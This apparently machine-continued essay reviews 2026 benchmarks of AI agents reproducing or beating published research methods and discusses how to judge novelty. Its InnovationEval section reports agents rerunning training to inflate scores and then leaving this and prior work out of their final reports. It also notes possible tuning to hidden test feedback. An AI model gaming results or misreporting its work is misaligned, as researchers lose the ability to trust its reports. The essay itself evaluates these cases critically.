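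Sakana AI describes the result as a novel algorithm. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, said he hadn't anticipated the agent's form of simulated annealing and was impressed that the agent had found it. He also thought people were still better at the initial planning, and gave much of the credit to the agent's enormous number of trials. Yoichi Iwata, who runs these contests at AtCoder, agreed that the solution went beyond what Nochide had expected, but pointed out that the human runner-up, yosupo, had also used large changes to escape from poor plans. Both experts were comparing the program with the expected solution and other entries, a much smaller body of work than the published research on optimisation.

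## How do agents fare against published methods?

Several benchmarks from 2026 test agents against published research methods. A team has usually spent months on such a method, while AtCoder contestants write their programs in a few hours, and the team has already had to show that the method improves on earlier work. The agent works on the problem that the paper solved, usually without seeing the paper's solution, and the examiners compare the agent's results with the paper's.

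FrontierCS 2 (Mang et al., October 2026), the benchmark with the private information retrieval task, covers the widest range of subjects. Its 48 tasks come from 13 areas of computer science, including databases, cryptography, robotics and bioinformatics.

### Tasks made by deletion

To build a task, Mang and colleagues take the code that a paper's authors released, find the part that implements the paper's contribution, and delete it. They leave everything else in place. The deleted code becomes the human reference, which is convenient because it already runs in that repository on the workloads the paper used. (They built 47 tasks this way. In the other, the agent attacks 200 published instances of a cryptographic problem.)

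One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method for generating video faster. Video models spend most of their time on attention, the calculation that relates each part of a video to the others. SVG-EAR groups similar parts into clusters, calculates some blocks of attention exactly, and estimates the rest from the clusters' averages. Because it can calculate only a limited number of blocks exactly, it chooses those where the estimate would be furthest off. Mang and colleagues deleted the code that averages the clusters, chooses the blocks and computes them. The agent has to write the missing functions, which the rest of the program still calls, and it can edit only the files they were in.

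The agent has five hours. Its computer can reach only a relay that forwards its calls to the language model and its submissions to the judge, so it can't search the web or download the authors' code. It can submit a version at any time and get a development score. Many tasks allow 100 scored submissions, but some compute-heavy machine-learning tasks allow only three. At the end, the agent picks one version for the judge to run on held-out workloads. The judge doesn't substitute the version with the best development score, because Mang and colleagues consider choosing what to submit part of a researcher's work.

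A run passes only if the final version beats the reference on every metric in every held-out workload, where beating the reference means meeting a threshold the examiners set for each metric. On the video task, the agent's version must take at most 0.96 times as long as the reference, and three measures of image quality must stay within narrow bands around the reference's values.

An agent also can't pass the video task by restoring the original code from memory, because passing requires code that runs faster than the reference. The models may well have seen some of the deleted code in training, since one task comes from a 2008 paper and another from a 2017 paper. An agent that remembers the original design has an advantage over the people who invented it.

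### Results

Mang and colleagues tested 12 agents, each a different model in one harness, and ran each agent once per task. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code came first, passing 28 of its 48 runs (58%). Every other agent passed fewer than half. On 16 tasks, no agent passed.

These figures are already changing. In a December news article, Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, Opus 5.5 is still first with 28 passes, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon with 26 each. Argon had passed fewer than half in the October results. A gap of two passes is too small to show which model is better. If the 48 tasks were a random sample of such problems, the 95% interval for Opus 5.5's pass rate would be about 44% to 71%.

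To compare agents and tasks on one scale, Mang and colleagues fitted a model much like the one behind Elo ratings, with tasks as the opponents. The chance that a run beats the reference on a metric is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + u − β))

where θ is the agent's strength, β is the difficulty of the metric, and u is how far this particular run falls above or below the agent's usual level. According to the fit, the median task is about as hard as the best agent can handle, meaning that an agent of Opus 5.5's strength would pass it about half the time.

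The fit also indicates how little one run reveals about one task. The standard deviation of u is 2.04, so an agent whose strength equals a metric's difficulty has a 50% chance in an average run, but 89% in a run one standard deviation above average and 11% in a run one below. This variation comes partly from luck and partly from how well the task suits the agent, and one run per task isn't enough to separate the two.

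### Why a higher score isn't a pass

Each run also gets a final score from 0 to 100, on a scale that varies by task. Most runs that scored higher than the reference still failed, because they missed the threshold on at least one metric or workload. Some runs passed with a score no higher than the reference's.

This happens because the score combines several measurements into one number, so a large gain on one can hide a loss on another. For example, one task asks the agent to compress the cache in which a language model stores what it has read, while keeping the model able to answer questions about the text. The score for each text is the share of questions answered correctly, multiplied by 0.75 + 0.25e. When the cache is no larger than the reference's, e depends only on r, the speedup over the reference:

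e = 0.5 + log₁₀(r) / 6, kept between 0 and 1

If the reference answers 80% of the questions correctly, it scores 80 × 0.875 = 70. A version that runs ten times as fast but answers only 77% correctly scores higher, at 77 × 0.917 = 70.6.

On the video task, most runs were faster than the reference on every clip, but none passed because none stayed within all the limits on image quality. GPT-6 Astra came closest. It kept the published method's design but measured the error of the estimates instead of predicting it. Every few steps, its program calculates the exact attention for a small sample and checks how well several budgets would have reproduced it. It then uses the smallest budget that keeps the error under a limit. Astra also corrected a bias that the published method leaves in its estimates.

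The resulting program was faster than SVG-EAR on every held-out clip, and on average its videos were closer to those from the full calculation, but it failed on image quality in two clips. Graded by averages, it would have counted as an improvement on a published method. The stricter rule makes sense if users need every video to be good, but it also means that a promising result counts as a failure, so anyone looking for useful ideas in these runs would have to look at the failures too.

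### A faster circuit that takes up more room

The rule of beating every metric applies only to the metrics that the examiners list. One task shows the effect of leaving something out.

A network switch must choose which waiting packet to send next. BBQ, a published circuit design, assigns each packet a priority and can find the most urgent one millions of times per second. It uses a tree of bits to record which priorities have packets waiting. The circuit counts the packets below each bit so it can clear the bit when the last one leaves. The agent rewrites the logic of the tree's levels. To pass, its circuit must work correctly and beat BBQ on throughput and worst-case delay for trees of every size tested, one of which is larger than any the agent can try while it works.

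A circuit's clock can run only as fast as its slowest step allows. On BBQ's smaller trees, that step begins by reading a counter from memory. The previous operation may have just changed the counter, so the circuit must check the value against recent updates before using it. Gemini 4 Argon's design does most of this check during the read, leaving little to do when the value arrives. Claude Opus 5.5 moved all the counters from memory into registers, which are small, fast storage elements within the circuit. Its design updates a whole level of the tree in one clock cycle, so on the development trees no operation has to wait for a read.

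Only these two agents and GPT-6.1 Sol passed. Opus 5.5's circuit has the fastest clock and the highest final score. But it is also the biggest of the three passing circuits on the largest tree tested, and its design can't support trees as large as those BBQ was meant for. Argon's circuit is roughly the size of the original, so an engineer with little room on the chip might well prefer it, but neither the score nor the pass accounts for size. Mang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like theirs should report such drawbacks alongside the pass.

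Moving the counters to registers wasn't enough by itself. Other agents also did this, and their circuits were slower than BBQ on the largest tree.

### Two benchmarks from early 2026

In February, before FrontierCS 2, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built *ResearchGym* from five machine-learning papers from 2025 conferences, removing each paper's method from its repository. They chose the five from 1,387 candidates, mostly by discarding papers that had no public code, had no objective measure of success or needed a lot of computing. Each repository still contained the older methods that the paper had compared its own with, and these served as baselines. The five tasks divide into 39 sub-tasks, usually different datasets, and each task has one main sub-task.

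The researchers' main agent ran GPT-5 with a budget of 12 hours and $10, and attempted each of the five tasks three times. It could search the web and the scientific literature, but the researchers blocked anything after October 2024 and 160 addresses related to the papers. On average, it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Only one of the 15 runs beat the strongest baseline on the main sub-task.

| Task and metric | Strongest baseline | Best of three GPT-5 runs | Withheld method |
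|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones, accuracy (%) | 86.75 | 80.42 | 88.01 |
| Dividing materials-science text into tokens, F1 score | 84.40 | 41.85 | 85.35 |
| Matching images to text, recall (%) | 60.65 | 58.95 | 63.35 |
| Explaining time-series predictions, CPD (A) | 0.448 | 0.589 | 0.463 |
| Explaining time-series predictions, CPD (Z) | 0.573 | 0.525 | 0.602 |
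| Reinforcement learning from stored experience, average return | 3395 | 1407 | 4102 |

The successful run was on the time-series task. Garikaparthi and colleagues count it as surpassing a method that had earned a spotlight at ICML 2025, based on the average of two metrics. The run beat that method by 31% on one version of CPD and fell 8% short of it on the other. They report the average, an 11.5% improvement, but the run would have failed under the rule in FrontierCS 2.

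In one variation, the researchers gave the agent a short description of the withheld method's main idea. On the task about learning new categories, the agent implemented the idea faithfully and reached 78.52% accuracy, slightly less than its best run without the hint. On materials-science text, the hint raised its result from about half of the published score to 83% of it, still below the baseline. On the reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the idea, which was to train a model to generate extra experience to learn from, but a bug in its program stopped the model from producing any, and the average return was 71. Difficulty getting experiments to work seems to have held the agent back more than a lack of ideas, though this rests on a few runs.

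More time didn't help either. Results usually levelled off after about nine hours. When the researchers resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 had similar difficulties.

The other early benchmark, *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026), also from February, gives agents less to start from. Its 20 tasks come from 17 machine-learning papers. For each task, the agent gets a problem, a dataset and a metric, but no code for any existing method. The target is the best published result the researchers could find. They tested 14 combinations of model and harness, with models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini that were already old at the time. Each run lasted 24 hours, and each agent tried each task at least ten times.

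Agents beat the published result on four tasks and fell short on 16. A task counts as a win if at least one run beat the published result, so each published result was compared with the best of roughly 140 attempts. Only about 1.6% of all results beat the published ones, and more than 40% of runs didn't produce a valid submission.

The four published methods that the agent beat were mostly modest. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the published result of 90.5% came from one language model trained in the standard way. The agent trained two such models and a third, simpler one to combine their answers, and reached 93.1%. Combining models like this is a familiar way to gain a few points, though Lupidi and colleagues describe it as an original solution. In the second case, the agent averaged three models and beat a paper that had introduced a new training objective.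 In the third, it trained a more recent model in the ordinary way and beat a method from 2020. In the fourth, it trained a network on past ride-sharing data and beat a general forecasting model that hadn't been trained on that dataset. These are sensible choices, but they give little evidence about whether the agent could invent a method that experts would find useful.

All of these scores are for agents from 2024 and 2025. The rise from one success in 15 runs to 28 in 48 doesn't measure the rate of progress, because the tasks, budgets and rules for success all differ.

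### InnovationEval

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Owen (2026) answers no. His evidence comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents try to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first results in a summary with the same title.

So far, the test uses one paper. It introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of training a language model in which the model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were trained too early to have seen the paper. Each had to develop a new technique for the same stage of training and beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

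The grade is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent achieved:

share of gain = (agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for instance, an agent that reached 51.5 would get 15%. This measure is much harsher than ResearchGym's, which divides the agent's score by the published one. GPT-5's best accuracy in learning new categories was 91% of the published score, but the baseline it had been given was already at 99%. By InnovationEval's measure, the agent would get about −500%.

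GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Its technique slowed training considerably, and part of its gain came from practices that the examiners ruled out. The figure fell to 15% when they excluded those practices and compared results after similar training times. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

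The excluded practice was to rerun nearly identical training runs and keep the best result, so that random variation would make the technique look better. Transcripts show that both agents recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports also described the techniques in detail while barely acknowledging the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye aren't sure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but either way people had to check every result.

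The newer models available by the time the report was ready had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. They did better than the earlier models but still didn't match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial version of SDPO. It never named SDPO in its account, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. The examiners also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but as with the hints in ResearchGym, knowing the idea wasn't enough to match the published result.

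### Why the verdicts differ

An agent that beats experts' code on 28 of 48 tasks seems much more capable than one that achieves 15% of a paper's gain. Part of this difference comes from the models tested, since InnovationEval didn't include Opus 5.5. But both tests included GPT-6 Astra, which also fell short on SDPO despite its apparent knowledge of the method.

The two tests require different amounts of improvement. On a FrontierCS 2 task, an agent can pass by making the published approach somewhat faster without making anything else worse. Researchers often release code that demonstrates an idea but isn't fully optimized for speed, so careful engineering may be enough. In InnovationEval, the agent starts from the method that came before the paper and has to improve on it by as much as the paper did.

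Another reason is probably that some tasks give faster and more reliable feedback than others. A program that sorts data or searches a database can be timed fairly reliably within minutes, so an agent can test one small change after another. Training a language model takes much longer and the results vary from run to run, which makes it harder to recognise a good idea and easier to mistake luck for one. Both agents deliberately used reruns to take advantage of this variation.

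Memory may also help more in FrontierCS 2, because some of its papers are old enough to be in the models' training data, whereas Epoch AI looked for one that wasn't. On the other hand, InnovationEval uses only one paper, and one hard problem isn't enough to show how agents would do on others. Its negative conclusion is also about a more demanding goal, automating AI research, which would require agents to find improvements dependably and report them honestly. An agent that fails 42% of the time can still be very useful to a researcher who checks its work.

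A third result from the autumn is more favourable to agents than the other two. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, describe a Google system in which several specialised agents work together. They gave it 107 research problems from recent papers, and it beat the best human result on 86 of them. The average improvement across the problems was 25.2%. In an audit, they reran the code to confirm the reported numbers and checked that each written method matched its program.

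That success rate may partly reflect ScientistTwo's starting point. According to Nam and colleagues, it begins by setting up state-of-the-art methods as baselines, so it can apparently study and extend the method it has to beat. Researchers usually have that advantage too. ScientistTwo is therefore a test of improving on known work, while InnovationEval tests whether an agent can reach a result of that size without seeing how people did it.

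### What the examiners supply

In all these benchmarks, people have already chosen the problem and the measure of success. FrontierCS 2 also fixes where the new method goes: the missing functions have names, the rest of the program calls them, and the agent knows which files to edit. The deletion is also a strong hint that this part of the program matters and that somebody found a better way to do it, neither of which a researcher looking for a new project would know.

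The agent still has to find smaller gaps within the task. On the packet-scheduling task, it had to work out which step was limiting the clock speed. On the private-lookup task, one agent noticed that the server was sending values the client rarely needed. But nobody asked the agents whether packet scheduling was worth improving, or whether the existing designs lacked something more important than speed. Hodges's prompt left more of the choice of what to improve to the agent.

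Of these benchmarks, ResearchGym perhaps best shows what agents do when the approach is left open, because Garikaparthi and colleagues compared the ideas behind different runs. They examined more than 20 runs on the task about learning new categories. The agents gave their methods different names, such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, but every method combined small add-on modules for the new material with a penalty for changing the parts of the model that mattered for the old. On each of the other tasks, most runs also produced variations on a single approach. The prompt strongly encouraged the agents to search the literature for inspiration, but they rarely did, and they often took their approach from the baseline code they were given.

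## What separates a new method from a recombination of old ones?

The agents in ResearchGym gave their methods new names, though most of the methods were variations on one approach. Recognizing that a new name doesn't make a method new is easier than saying what does, because that depends on who or what the method is supposed to be new to and how different it has to be.

### New to whom?

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A student who thinks of Tit for Tat without having heard of it is creative only in the psychological sense. Psychological creativity matters for understanding how someone thinks, but a researcher who wants a better algorithm needs historical creativity.

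The psychological sense is hard to apply to a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably trained on much of the Axelrod library, and it could also read the code during the task. A model can repeat an idea from its training data without any sign that it is doing so, and outsiders usually can't search that data to check. Even finding the idea there wouldn't prove that the model copied it, because the model may have forgotten it and worked it out again.

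Anyone who claims a method is new has to specify the prior art they are comparing it with. A library is the easiest to check because it can be searched completely, but a method may be missing from it only because nobody added it. The published literature is a better standard, but nobody can search all of it. Novelty relative to the training data matters mainly for judging the agent, not the method. The usual way to ensure it is to choose a problem that people solved after the model's training ended, as Epoch AI tried to do for InnovationEval.

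### Three kinds of new idea

Boden also divided creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds untried possibilities within an established set of rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules, making previously impossible ideas possible.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, adding a statistical estimate to Tit for Tat is combinational. Training a lookup table over hundreds of generations is exploratory, because every table the search could produce was possible from the start. In competitions held in 2004 and 2005, some contestants entered teams of programs that recognised their teammates by a pattern of opening moves, and most of them then gave up points to raise the score of one. This may be transformational, because other contestants had assumed that each entry plays for itself.

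Most tests of agents leave little room for transformation because the organisers fix the form of an entry beforehand. Gideoni and colleagues got a much better mathematical bound by reformulating the problem themselves and having programs explore the larger space.

### Champion's rule

BayesianForgiver forgives a defection if its estimate of the opponent's cooperation rate is high enough. Danny Champion's entry to Axelrod's second tournament did much the same in 1980. According to Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second*, Champion's program cooperates for ten moves, plays Tit for Tat for the next fifteen, and then forgives every defection by an opponent that has cooperated more than 60% of the time. It forgives a less cooperative opponent with a probability equal to that opponent's cooperation rate.

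| | Champion | BayesianForgiver |
|---|---|---|
| After the opponent cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| What it measures | The opponent's cooperation rate so far | The same rate, adjusted slightly towards 50% |
| When it always forgives | Above 60% | Above a cut-off that falls during the match |
| Below the cut-off | Sometimes forgives, at random | Punishes |
| First 25 moves | Ten of cooperation, then Tit for Tat | Same formula as later |

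The main difference is the cut-off. Under the formula in Hodges's code, BayesianForgiver forgives a defection in round 25 only if the opponent has cooperated in at least 72% of the rounds so far. The cut-off falls to 64% by round 50, 58% by round 100 and 54% by round 200, so BayesianForgiver is stricter than Champion's program at first and more lenient after about 70 rounds.

The agent could have found this rule in the library. The list in Axelrod-Python's *Tournaments* matches Champion's original code to a strategy named SecondByChampion, which was in the library's documentation by April 2024, well before the experiment. Champion's program wasn't obscure, since it came second in 1980, though it came only 12th when Knight and colleagues reran the tournament using a version in which they had corrected a bug. Hodges's pull request doesn't mention Champion's program.

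### Is the moving cut-off new?

According to the pull request, existing forgiving strategies use fixed thresholds or probabilities, however confident they could be about the opponent. Champion's program is a partial exception, because its probability of forgiving varies with the opponent's record. Graham Eatherley's entry to the same tournament varies its probability throughout the game, forgiving each defection with a probability equal to the opponent's cooperation rate. Neither program accounts for how much evidence it has.

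Other strategies in the same Axelrod-Python file have cut-offs that change as the match goes on. Edward White's program cooperates for the first ten moves, then punishes a defection if the opponent has defected in at least half of the moves so far. This cut-off falls to a third from move 21, a quarter from move 55 and a fifth from move 149. After 19 moves, Rob Cave's program starts defecting against any opponent that has defected in more than 79% of moves, and it lowers this cut-off to 65% after 29 moves and 39% after 39. Both programs become less tolerant as they see more of the opponent's moves, whereas BayesianForgiver becomes more tolerant.

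The entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi is closer. It sometimes gives the opponent a "fresh start" by cooperating twice and resetting the scores it has been keeping. One condition is that the opponent's number of defections must be at least three standard deviations away from what a player tossing a coin would average. Over N moves, the coin-tosser averages N/2 defections with a standard deviation of √N/2. A mostly cooperative opponent therefore qualifies if its cooperation rate is at least

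0.5 + 1.5/√N

BayesianForgiver's standard deviation is roughly 0.5/√N for an opponent near the cut-off, so its own requirement is approximately

0.45 + 1.25/√N

Both formulas set the required level of cooperation at a base rate plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program requires 80% cooperation after 25 moves and 65% after 100, while BayesianForgiver requires 72% and 58%.

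Tideman and Chieruzzi had a different purpose, however. They were testing whether the opponent played at random, so an opponent that almost always defects can also get a fresh start. Their program also waits at least ten moves between fresh starts and takes account of the scores. BayesianForgiver applies its cut-off to every defection and forgives only cooperative opponents. Its only new feature is therefore a cut-off for each defection that falls as a Beta distribution becomes more certain. The broader claim that the library's forgiving strategies ignored confidence was wrong.

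### Older models of the opponent

The pull request's other claim was that no strategy in the library used Bayesian modelling of the opponent, but the library has older strategies that estimate an opponent's probabilities and update them during the match.

Axelrod-Python's *Strategy index* explains the rule behind Leslie Downing's entry to Axelrod's first tournament. The program estimates the chance α that its opponent will cooperate after the program cooperates, and the chance β that its opponent will cooperate after the program defects. With the usual payoffs, always cooperating should earn 3α points per move and always defecting 1 + 4β, and the program chooses whichever is higher. Against Tit for Tat, α should approach 1 and β should approach 0, so cooperation would earn 3 points and defection 1. But both estimates start at 0.5, which makes defection look better by 3 points to 1.5. The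 program therefore opened by defecting, and it finished tenth.

Downing's model is richer than BayesianForgiver's in that it accounts for whether the opponent responds to the program's moves, but it doesn't track how reliable its estimates are.

DBS (Derived Belief Strategy), the hand-designed strategy that did well in noisy tournaments, comes closer to doing so. According to Axelrod-Python's code, it estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, giving more weight to recent rounds, and searches five moves ahead for its best reply. If the opponent responds to an outcome the same way three times in a row, DBS treats that response as a fixed rule. By default, it drops the rule only after four violations in a row, so it can treat a single unexpected defection as an accident. This accounts for confidence crudely, but it serves much the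 same purpose as BayesianForgiver's formula.

Neither strategy applies Bayes' theorem, so neither contradicts the pull request's claim about the library, but the claim would not hold for the literature. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments between language models and ten older strategies, one of which they call Bayesian. This strategy assigns a probability to each of four kinds of opponent: Tit for Tat, one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that never forgives a defection. After every move, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem and plays the best response to the most likely opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros list it among the "classic" strategies and don't present it as their own, so the general idea was presumably familiar by then.

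Unlike BayesianForgiver, their player acts on its best guess, however unsure it is. None of these precedents matches BayesianForgiver exactly, so its formula may well be the first of its kind. But being first in this way is a weak form of historical creativity, because changing 0.45 to 0.46 would probably also produce a formula that nobody had used. In Boden's terms, BayesianForgiver is combinational, and all its main parts have close precedents.

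### Disk arrays and private lookups

Muse Wonder 1.0's use of the two RAID-6 checksums in the private-lookup task from FrontierCS 2 is harder to classify. The checksums work there because a QuarterPIR client, like a disk array that has lost two disks, has two unknowns in known places, and the two checksums give two equations to solve for them.

Suppose the client's values may differ from the server's in groups 2 and 5. The server adds up its values for all the groups, and then adds them up again after multiplying each value by its group number. The client calculates the same two sums from its own values and subtracts them from the server's. If the results are 7 and 26, then

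x + y = 7

2x + 5y = 26

so the client's value is off by 3 in group 2 and by 4 in group 5. The server never has to know which groups matter to the client. (RAID-6 uses a different kind of arithmetic, but the principle is the same.)

It's reasonable to argue that this isn't invention. RAID-6 is standard technology, and researchers on private information retrieval have long used error-correcting codes, which include these checksums. The task also pointed the agent to the reply, because passing required sending less data per lookup. Once an agent is looking for bytes to remove, trying a known code is a natural step. QuarterPIR's designers may not have tried very hard to remove those bytes. Mang and colleagues don't claim that the idea is new to cryptography, and someone may have already used it in a similar system.

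On the other hand, the specialists who designed QuarterPIR sent all the values, and most of the 12 agents passed the task without finding a comparable saving. Using the checksums also requires noticing that the client is missing at most two numbers and knows where they belong, a fact about this protocol that isn't in a textbook on disk arrays.

I find the second case stronger, and would call this a small invention even though it is also a recombination. But it is weak evidence about how often agents have such ideas, since it came from one of 576 runs and Mang and colleagues chose to describe it because it was unusual.

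### How agents usually succeed

A larger set of successes comes from Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *NatureBench*, who built 90 tasks from papers in Nature-family journals. The subjects include protein biology, molecular design and physical modelling. An agent gets the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper's method. It has four hours, usually one GPU, and no web search. Its score is

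g = (agent's result − published result) / |published result|

with the sign reversed for measures where lower is better.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested. It beat the published result by more than 10% on 16 of the 90 tasks (17.8%) and at least matched it on 47.8%. Newer models would probably score higher.

The 10% margin makes some wins impossible. If a paper reports 92% accuracy, even a perfect score would be less than 9% better. But agents could submit repeatedly during the run and see their scores on the hidden answers used for grading. Wang and colleagues screened out blatant abuse of this feedback, but ordinary tuning to the test could still have raised the scores.

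They also compared the agents' methods with those in the papers, across 900 runs by ten of the models. In 32.2% of the runs, the agent matched or beat the published result. These successes fell into six groups:

| How the agent succeeded | Share of successes |
|---|---|
| Turning the task into standard supervised prediction | 45.5% |
| Optimisation and tuning | 17.6% |
| Engineering a better pipeline | 11.0% |
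| Pretraining or a larger model | 8.6% |
| Using a method in line with the paper's | 9.0% |
| Using a different method chosen by reasoning about the science | 8.3% |

An agent asked which genes in a network contribute to cancer could make a table of measurements for each gene and train a standard classifier on the genes whose role is already known. This is supervised prediction, which means training a model on examples with known answers. Wang and colleagues call this approach methodological translation and contrast it with scientific invention.

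Muse Wonder 1.0 also translated a problem into a familiar form, by treating a private lookup as a disk failure. The RAID-6 construction works only for a problem with two unknowns in known places, so the agent had to find that structure first. By contrast, an agent can turn almost any dataset with known answers into a supervised prediction problem without understanding much about the science. A translation is better evidence of invention when it depends on something specific about the problem.

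Agents in NatureBench matched the published result in 37.7% of runs that used the same broad family of methods as the paper, and in 29.6% of runs that used another. This may be because generic methods lack something important, or only because the right kind of method was easier to guess on the easier tasks.

However, knowing the published method did not guarantee matching its result. In a separate check, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the papers and told it to reproduce the methods in them. It came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 tasks. Without the papers, and free to use any method, it fully matched or beat the result on 33. An agent that remembered a paper from training might therefore have gained less from it than expected.

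### Does all invention recombine?

Most of the source papers in NatureBench adapt established methods to new scientific settings. A sizeable share introduce new algorithms, and only a few formulate a new problem. If Nature-family journals publish recombinations, it seems unfair to dismiss an agent's method for being one.

The economist W. Brian Arthur made this argument more generally in *The Nature of Technology* (2009), writing that people build new technologies by combining existing ones. A jet engine, for example, combines a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine. Tit for Tat turns the ancient principle of an eye for an eye into a program. If every method is a recombination, calling one "only a recombination" can't separate good methods from bad ones.

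I think this is right, but not all combinations are equal. Patent law deals with the same problem by requiring an invention to be both new and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. An inventor can patent a combination of known parts if combining them wasn't obvious.

By that standard, BayesianForgiver is not very impressive. The Beta distribution is a textbook tool, and the library already contained strategies that forgave according to the opponent's rate of cooperation. Anyone who asked how reliable that rate was could soon have come up with something similar. The checksums in the private-lookup task combined ideas from more distant fields and required an observation that the other agents apparently missed.

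It is hard to judge in hindsight whether a method is new, because a good combination of old ones often looks obvious once someone has explained it. Comparing many independent attempts at the same problem helps. If eleven of twelve agents find an idea, it was probably easy to see, and if only one does, it may not have been. Rarity alone isn't enough, since a bad idea can also be rare. Agents also share much of their training data, so they may all miss something that a human specialist would notice immediately.

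Combinations also differ in how much their success reveals about the task. The checksums work because the client lacks at most two numbers, so the server only needs to send enough to recover two. We can therefore predict that the saving will grow with the number of groups, and that the method will fail if three groups can differ. An agent in AIRS-Bench beat a published result by averaging three models, but this trick gains a few points on many tasks, so its success revealed little about that particular task.

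BayesianForgiver falls somewhere between a new method and a recombination of old ones. Its rationale is that a player should be cautious when it has little evidence, which implies that the strategy will gain most early in a match. But it loses 97 points against Suspicious Tit for Tat because of that caution, so the rationale may be wrong.

A method can be hard to find even if people learn almost nothing from it. One strategy in the library, Evolved ANN, is a neural network with 17 inputs and a hidden layer of ten units. Nobody would have guessed its weights, and a person who reads them learns very little about how to play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

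## Can novelty be measured?

Someone had to read the code of tournament entries from 1980 to check whether BayesianForgiver was new, and this produced a list of similarities and differences, not a number. A benchmark with hundreds of entries needs a faster method. Researchers have tried measuring how far a solution is from known ones, asking a language model to rate its originality, and asking experts to search for earlier work.

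### Distance from known solutions

The simplest distance measure turns each solution into an embedding, like those that Kumar and colleagues used to compare the code of Core War programs, and looks for the closest match among the known solutions:

novelty = 1 − similarity to the most similar known solution

A distance measure of novelty gives an exact copy a score of 0. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested one such measure and nine other systems on research papers. They scored each paper against earlier papers on the same topic, then added a copy of the paper to that collection and scored it again. The novelty score should fall, and with the distance measure it always did. When they added a paraphrase instead, it fell 99% of the time.

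The measure did much worse when the old material came from several places. Liu and Zhai reworded a quarter of a paper's claims and planted each one in a different earlier paper. The novelty score fell for only 66% of papers, because no single earlier paper closely resembled the new one. They also collected 197 real cases in which a reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. Adding the named paper to the collection lowered the score in only 25% of these cases. In the rest, some other paper was already closer. This is a serious weakness for judging agents, since a method assembled from five old ones may not closely resemble any of them.

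Like the text comparison in CodeClash, a distance measure overrates the novelty of unusual code that implements an old method. An ordinary method will also look new if nobody has added it to the collection used for comparison.

### InnoGym

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, try to measure the distance between methods instead of texts. They started with 197 candidate problems, mostly from scientific and industrial competitions, and kept 18. All 18 are "improvable", meaning they have working solutions but none known to be the best possible.

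The performance gain of a solution s is

G(s) = V(s) − V*

where V(s) is its score and V* is the best known score. Its novelty is

N(s) = C(s) × min D(s, h)

The minimum is over all known solutions h, D is the distance between two solutions, and C(s) is 1 for a valid submission and 0 for an invalid one. To calculate D, a coding agent summarises each program's method in prose and pseudocode. GPT-5 then compares the two summaries on six aspects, such as problem framing and architecture, and rates each from 0 (the same) to 4 (completely different). D is the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. For example, ratings of 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 give 16/24 × 100, or about 67.

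The researchers tested three harnesses with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 on ten of the tasks. Each run could last 12 hours, and they kept the best of three. No agent beat the best human solution on any task, and on two tasks no agent managed a valid submission. These are four of the results:

| Task | Best known score | Agent's score | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing circles into a square | 2.635 | 2.627 | 25 |
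| Recognising imagined movements from brain signals | 76.33 | 40.67 | 67 |
| Detecting trojans in a language model | 57.70 | 2.90 | 33 |
| Classifying images of cells | 99.76 | 0.09 | 83 |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the agents had enough novel ideas but couldn't turn them into robust programs. The cell-image result suggests that high novelty scores may instead come from programs that fail. That program got the experiment's highest novelty score but performed only about as well as random guessing would on a task with 1,108 classes. A program that fails at its task will differ from the winning programs in many ways, and C(s) only checks that the submission is valid. The researchers don't count such a result as innovation, because they require performance at least close to the best known, but it also isn't good evidence of a novel idea.

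The novelty scores are also hard to interpret because each of the ten tasks had only two to five known human solutions. On eight of the tasks, those solutions were more than 50 points apart on average. Solutions from agents in the best harness averaged 57 points from the nearest human solution, so they may have been no more unusual than another human contestant's would be.

In another experiment, the researchers told an agent to be innovative on three tasks. Its novelty score rose on two and fell on the third, and its performance fell on all three.

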